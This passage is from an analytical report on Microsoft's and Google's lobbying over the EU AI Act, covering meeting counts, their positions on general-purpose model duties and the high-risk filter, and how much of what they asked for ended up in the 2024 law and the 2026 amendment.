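The companies also resisted reporting on the environmental impact of foundation models. Microsoft wanted the text to refer to "energy efficiency" instead, but a model can become more efficient while its environmental impact grows. If it needs half as much electricity to answer each question but gets four times as many questions, it uses twice as much electricity overall. Reporting only on efficiency would also leave out the water that datacentres use for cooling. Google objected to the environmental requirement too, though the Observatory doesn't say why.

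### The high-risk filter

Parliament wanted to let providers opt out of the high-risk rules by notifying the authorities. Microsoft supported the opt-out but not the notification. It argued that authorities lacked the resources to handle the notices, and that companies should assess their own systems and keep the results in case an authority asked for them. The point about resources is reasonable, since thousands of companies might send notices, but an authority can only ask for an assessment if it knows the system exists. Without notices or a public register, it might not find out about a faulty hiring tool until a rejected applicant complained, and most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down. The Observatory reports no comparable request from Google.

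On 7 September, 118 organisations called for the EU to scrap the opt-out and return to the Commission's wording. Their statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, published by Aszódi (2023) for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a company could "unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them". *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), by the European digital rights network EDRi, added that companies have a profit motive to understate their risks.

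The Spanish presidency's compromise of 25 September gave Microsoft part of what it wanted. According to the Council of the EU, listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could use three criteria to decide that its system was not. The provider would have to keep its reasoning and hand it over on request, as Microsoft wanted. It would also have to register the system in a database, and authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections. Registration let authorities find the systems without having to answer every notice.

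Parliament's negotiators wanted to give providers even more freedom in applying the criteria, and the talks of 2 and 3 October ended without agreement. On 13 October, Parliament's own legal service criticised the compromise for leaving "wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk. The Observatory calls this a legal opinion, but Parliament told Schmalenberger (2023, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*) that the legal service had written an informal paper and no formal opinion.

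Despite the criticism, negotiators agreed on the wording of the classification rules at the next trilogue, on 24 October, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

### Did they change their minds?

The dates suggest that Microsoft was partly adjusting to events. In March, when members of Parliament were still arguing about whether to regulate models, it opposed doing so. It proposed duties on models in late May, after Parliament's committees had already voted for them. Most of its known requests on the EU text after that would have lightened the duties or applied them to fewer companies.

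But no EU draft included licences, so adjustment to the AI Act doesn't explain why Microsoft called for them. According to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the company still supported a global licensing regime for frontier models on 26 October, two weeks after its updated paper on the AI Act. Supporting licences carried little risk for Microsoft while no government was about to introduce them, and they might have hurt smaller rivals more.

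The paper of 13 October is better evidence of a real change, because Microsoft was addressing governments that were about to decide. France was already complaining that the duties Parliament proposed were too strict, so Microsoft could have argued for dropping them, but it asked for binding rules on the strongest models. Microsoft had probably come to accept that the makers of such models should have some legal duties, while Parliament's progress influenced when it said so and how much regulation it supported. It was still much less willing to let the law decide who checked its work.

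In 2022, Google criticized the Council's French draft for shifting the burden to model makers. In its October 2023 paper, when the alternative was Parliament's rules, Google wrote that it "remain[ed] convinced" by the Council's view that the law should regulate systems according to their use. It offered its performance-based tier only "if an additional tier is required".

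## Whom did they lobby, and how much of what they wanted became law?

Google had more recorded meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament than any other lobbyist, and Microsoft came third, but the law adopted in 2024 gave them only part of what they asked for. Makers of the most powerful models don't have to bring in outside experts to test them, but all makers of general-purpose models have some duties, and companies have to disclose that their chatbots are machines.

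### Meetings with Parliament and the Commission

In a February 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 1,012 meetings about AI between MEPs and 551 lobbyists. It drew these from a database of 35,287 lobby meetings that MEPs had published by 16 January 2023, including any whose entry mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on AI.

Google had 28 of the meetings (2.8%), the European consumer organisation BEUC had 18, and Microsoft had 14 (1.4%). Companies and trade associations together accounted for 56%, and civil society groups for 13%. Google and Microsoft therefore had only a small share of the business meetings.

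The count includes meetings on AI in general and goes back to 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Some of Google's 28 meetings may therefore have had little to do with the Act.

In a second count, Corporate Europe Observatory found 277 meetings on AI between January and 12 October 2023; 185 of them (67%) were with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Parliament's negotiators suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had four meetings each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US technology companies, had seven.

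After Parliament settled its position in June, lobbyists turned to the Commission. Senior Commission officials recorded 97 meetings on AI in 2023, and 84 of them (87%) were with industry. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their private offices, more than any other lobbyist. Civil society groups combined had twelve.

The true totals are certainly higher. Only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings, and some did so only after the Observatory contacted them. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported a meeting on AI. MEPs' assistants didn't have to report anything, although one told the Observatory that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, because assistants do the drafting. The same assistant said Microsoft had an office a hundred metres from Parliament and regular meetings there, so it already knew people when a bill arrived.

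Lobbying records are even less complete for the Council, where diplomats don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists. Microsoft and Google both lobbied governments there, sending them position papers in autumn 2023, but the number of meetings they had is unknown.

It's harder to tell whether industry's real share was higher or lower than the recorded one. The Greens and the Left reported nearly half of the civil society meetings in the first count. If they were more careful about reporting than other political groups, the figures understate industry's share.

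### The chief executives and the AI Pact

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to the minutes, he told her that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made transatlantic cooperation on responsible AI "even more important".

On 24 May 2023 Pichai met Thierry Breton, the commissioner for digital policy. The Observatory writes that they met to announce the AI Pact, a voluntary agreement for AI companies to follow until the Act took effect. MLex's *Google asked to help with ‘AI pact’ by EU digital chief* (2023), which summarises an official statement, reports that Breton asked Pichai to help set it up. On that account, the Commission wanted the pact at least as much as Google did.

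There is little sign that the voluntary pact weakened the case for a binding law, since Parliament voted for binding duties on foundation models three weeks later.

Pichai met three commissioners in one day, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article in Social Europe. Bram Vranken, who wrote it, works for Corporate Europe Observatory, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the group's other findings. Smith visited the Commission for Microsoft about a month after Pichai, on the trip when he presented his five points. The Commission's meetings on AI peaked that June and July.

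### Trade associations, start-ups and the US government

Both companies also had allies who made similar arguments. The most direct was BSA, a software trade association that the Observatory says Microsoft created in 1988. In September 2022, BSA led ten associations in urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They said the rules would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and badly damage open-source development (BSA, 2022).

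Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, told the Observatory that large technology companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign. The alliance advised the firms not to, because it saw no benefit for them.

Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, did sign. It told the Observatory that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would also have had to comply with the rules. The second point is fair, since a start-up can build a general-purpose model. The Observatory also mentions a complaint by three MEPs about "covert misleading ways" of lobbying by such groups, but that complaint concerned the Digital Services Act.

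The associations lobbied again during the trilogues. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that BSA and others wrote to the Council and Parliament on 29 September, asking them to focus on high-risk uses.

The US government made much the same case in an unofficial paper in autumn 2022. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the paper went to the Commission and to officials in some European capitals. The government warned that risk-management duties for makers of general-purpose AI could be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It also opposed requiring the makers to help their customers comply, which would have involved disclosing confidential information.

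These were the companies' arguments, but the paper also covered border control and intelligence-sharing, where the US government had its own interests. The Observatory doesn't show that either company helped write it. In August 2023, the US sent a second paper with suggested edits, including one that would require the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

### What the Act gave them

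The table compares the companies' main requests with the law as adopted in 2024. Each row includes a judgement of how closely the law matches the request, whatever the reason for the match.

| Issue | What they asked for | What the Act says | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the deployer | Both wanted a separate class of deployers. Microsoft also backed treating whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose as its provider | Articles 25 and 26 do both, but the original supplier usually has to help | Partly won |
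| Duties on general-purpose models | No special rules in 2022. In 2023, duties only for the most capable models (Microsoft), and only in high-risk uses (Google) | Article 53 puts duties on all general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones | Lost |
| Tier for the most capable models | Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only this tier. Google wanted to define it by performance, if it had to exist | Articles 51 and 55 create the tier on top of the general duties. It depends on capability, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Partly won |
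| Independent checks on models | Microsoft wanted to remove independent experts. Google opposed compulsory outside testing | Article 55 requires testing but lets the developer do it | Won |
| Copyright summary | Both wanted to delete it | Article 53 requires a public summary of training content | Lost |
| Energy reporting | Microsoft wanted to report on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact. Google also objected | Annex XI requires a figure for energy consumption, for the authorities only | Partly won |
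| Chatbots and text | Transparency rules only for images, audio and video (Microsoft) or deepfakes (Google) | Article 50 covers chatbots and generated text | Lost |
| High-risk filter | Microsoft wanted companies to assess themselves without notifying anyone | Article 6 allows self-assessment but requires registration | Partly won |

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the restaurant in Microsoft's example becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it uses the text-analysis service to shortlist applicants (first row). The Czech letter's signatories wanted this outcome, which gives the restaurant a more demanding role than Microsoft had suggested in 2021.

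The supplier has to give the restaurant information and technical access, unless it has clearly told customers not to turn its service into a high-risk system. This exception is close to the loophole Mozilla warned about in 2022, but it doesn't exempt the maker of the underlying model from Article 53.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every model maker to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Parliament's version would have required a summary only of copyrighted material. The companies had tried to delete that duty and ended up with a broader one. The burden on them depends on how much detail a template from the Commission's AI Office requires.

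Model makers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. Makers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

Google got more of what it wanted on the top tier than the computation threshold suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. This is roughly the capability testing Google had asked for. Exceeding the computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the tier, and the Commission can change the threshold.

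But the threshold is a tenth of the one in the Spanish draft of 28 November 2023, so it covers more models. The Commission can also consider the number of users when deciding whether to add a model to the tier, although Google had called that a poor measure of risk.

The companies' clearest success was on outside testing. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists model evaluation among the extra duties for the top tier, but the Act doesn't require an independent expert to carry it out. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it may never do so.

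Most providers of high-risk systems can also check their own compliance, but the Commission had proposed that from the start.

Microsoft had also asked for an exemption for models that aren't on the market, and it got a partial one. A model still in the laboratory is exempt, but according to a recital, it counts as being on the market once its maker sells a product built on it.

The Act requires information on energy consumption, which Microsoft's proposed wording, "energy efficiency", would have left out. But the public can't see the figure, and the Act doesn't require information on the water used in cooling.

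Neither company got the disclosure rules it wanted, whichever way Microsoft's request is read. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it's obvious. They must also mark generated text so that software can recognise it, as far as technically feasible.

The European Commission's *Article 6* lets a provider decide that its system isn't high-risk if, for example, the system only performs "a narrow procedural task". The paperwork is largely the same as in the Spanish compromise of September 2023, so Microsoft's customers don't have to notify the authorities but still have to register.

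The filter doesn't exempt systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. In hiring, software that ranks applicants by their CVs almost certainly profiles them, while software that only converts CVs to a common format may not.

### How much was due to lobbying?

How much the companies got depends partly on which earlier text the Act is compared with. The Act is worse for them than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which didn't regulate general-purpose models, but quite a lot better than Parliament's text of June 2023, because it requires a systemic risk assessment only for the top tier of models and doesn't make developers involve independent experts.

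Even those gains may not have come from the companies' lobbying. France, Germany and Italy had also opposed Parliament's approach, and France and Germany had start-ups to protect. France's Mistral AI had raised €105 million four weeks after it was founded in May, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of "disproportionate compliance costs".

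Vranken writes that O played "a key role" in turning the French government against the rules. So even by the campaigners' account, much of the pressure on France came from a European competitor of Google.

The Observatory replies, in effect, that these start-ups weren't so separate from the American companies. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was a major investor. Those ties may help explain why the start-ups and the American companies made similar arguments, but they aren't evidence that Google directed the start-ups, and Mistral had plenty of reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

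The outcome fits pressure from European governments somewhat better than control by Microsoft and Google, judging by where their interests differed. The exemption for open-source models benefited Mistral, which had released its first model openly, more than Microsoft or Google, whose most important models were closed. Microsoft's request to leave smaller models out altogether failed.

The change most likely to reflect Microsoft's and Google's influence is the removal of the requirement for independent experts. Both companies asked for it, and the US government asked for something similar. But governments that wanted no binding rules for models would also have been happy to drop the requirement, and none of the published documents shows whose objection persuaded the negotiators.

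Lawmakers would also have heard calls for lighter rules from businesses outside the technology industry. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines 505 responses from organisations to the Commission's 2020 white paper consultation. Respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, from 1 to 5. Businesses' ratings averaged 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs.

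Technology companies and their associations averaged 4.06 and other businesses averaged 4.22, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The study had only 52 technology respondents, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

These scores are high for organisations that supposedly opposed regulation, but the questions didn't cover who should have to meet the requirements. A company could give human oversight a 5 and still want its customers to be responsible for it, which is roughly what Google and Microsoft argued for years. The consultation also took place before general-purpose AI became an issue, so the study is better evidence of how business generally felt about AI rules than of the fight in 2023.

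When the Observatory asked for comment on its February 2023 report, Google didn't respond and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request.

### After the law passed

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Model makers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which Google and Microsoft both signed. While the code was being drafted, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of trying to weaken it. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that the companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process".

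Google kept arguing for lighter regulation. At a Politico summit in Brussels in autumn 2025, Walker called on the EU to "oversee outputs, not inputs" and to fill gaps in existing law instead of writing sweeping rules. The Act's training summary and computation threshold are both rules about inputs. He also called the Digital Omnibus, a planned package of amendments to EU digital laws, an encouraging step.

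The omnibus amendment to the AI Act, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Providers that use the high-risk filter still have to register, but can submit less information.

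For now, this leaves the law nearly the opposite of what the companies wanted in 2022. Makers of general-purpose models already have duties, but most of the duties for companies that sell or use hiring tools don't apply yet.

In January 2026, the Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that the omnibus resulted largely from lobbying by technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a page that collects companies' replies to such allegations, shows no response from Google or Microsoft. The delay helps companies that sell high-risk systems, but late standards would have been a problem for the EU even without lobbying.

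Both companies still have a large presence in Brussels. Google had more meetings with Parliament and the Commission than any single European company, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). Microsoft spent €7 million a year on lobbying and Google €4.5 million. A separate analysis by the Dutch publication Emerce ranked Microsoft among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026. These figures cover all the companies' lobbying, including on competition and privacy, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier counts for AI.
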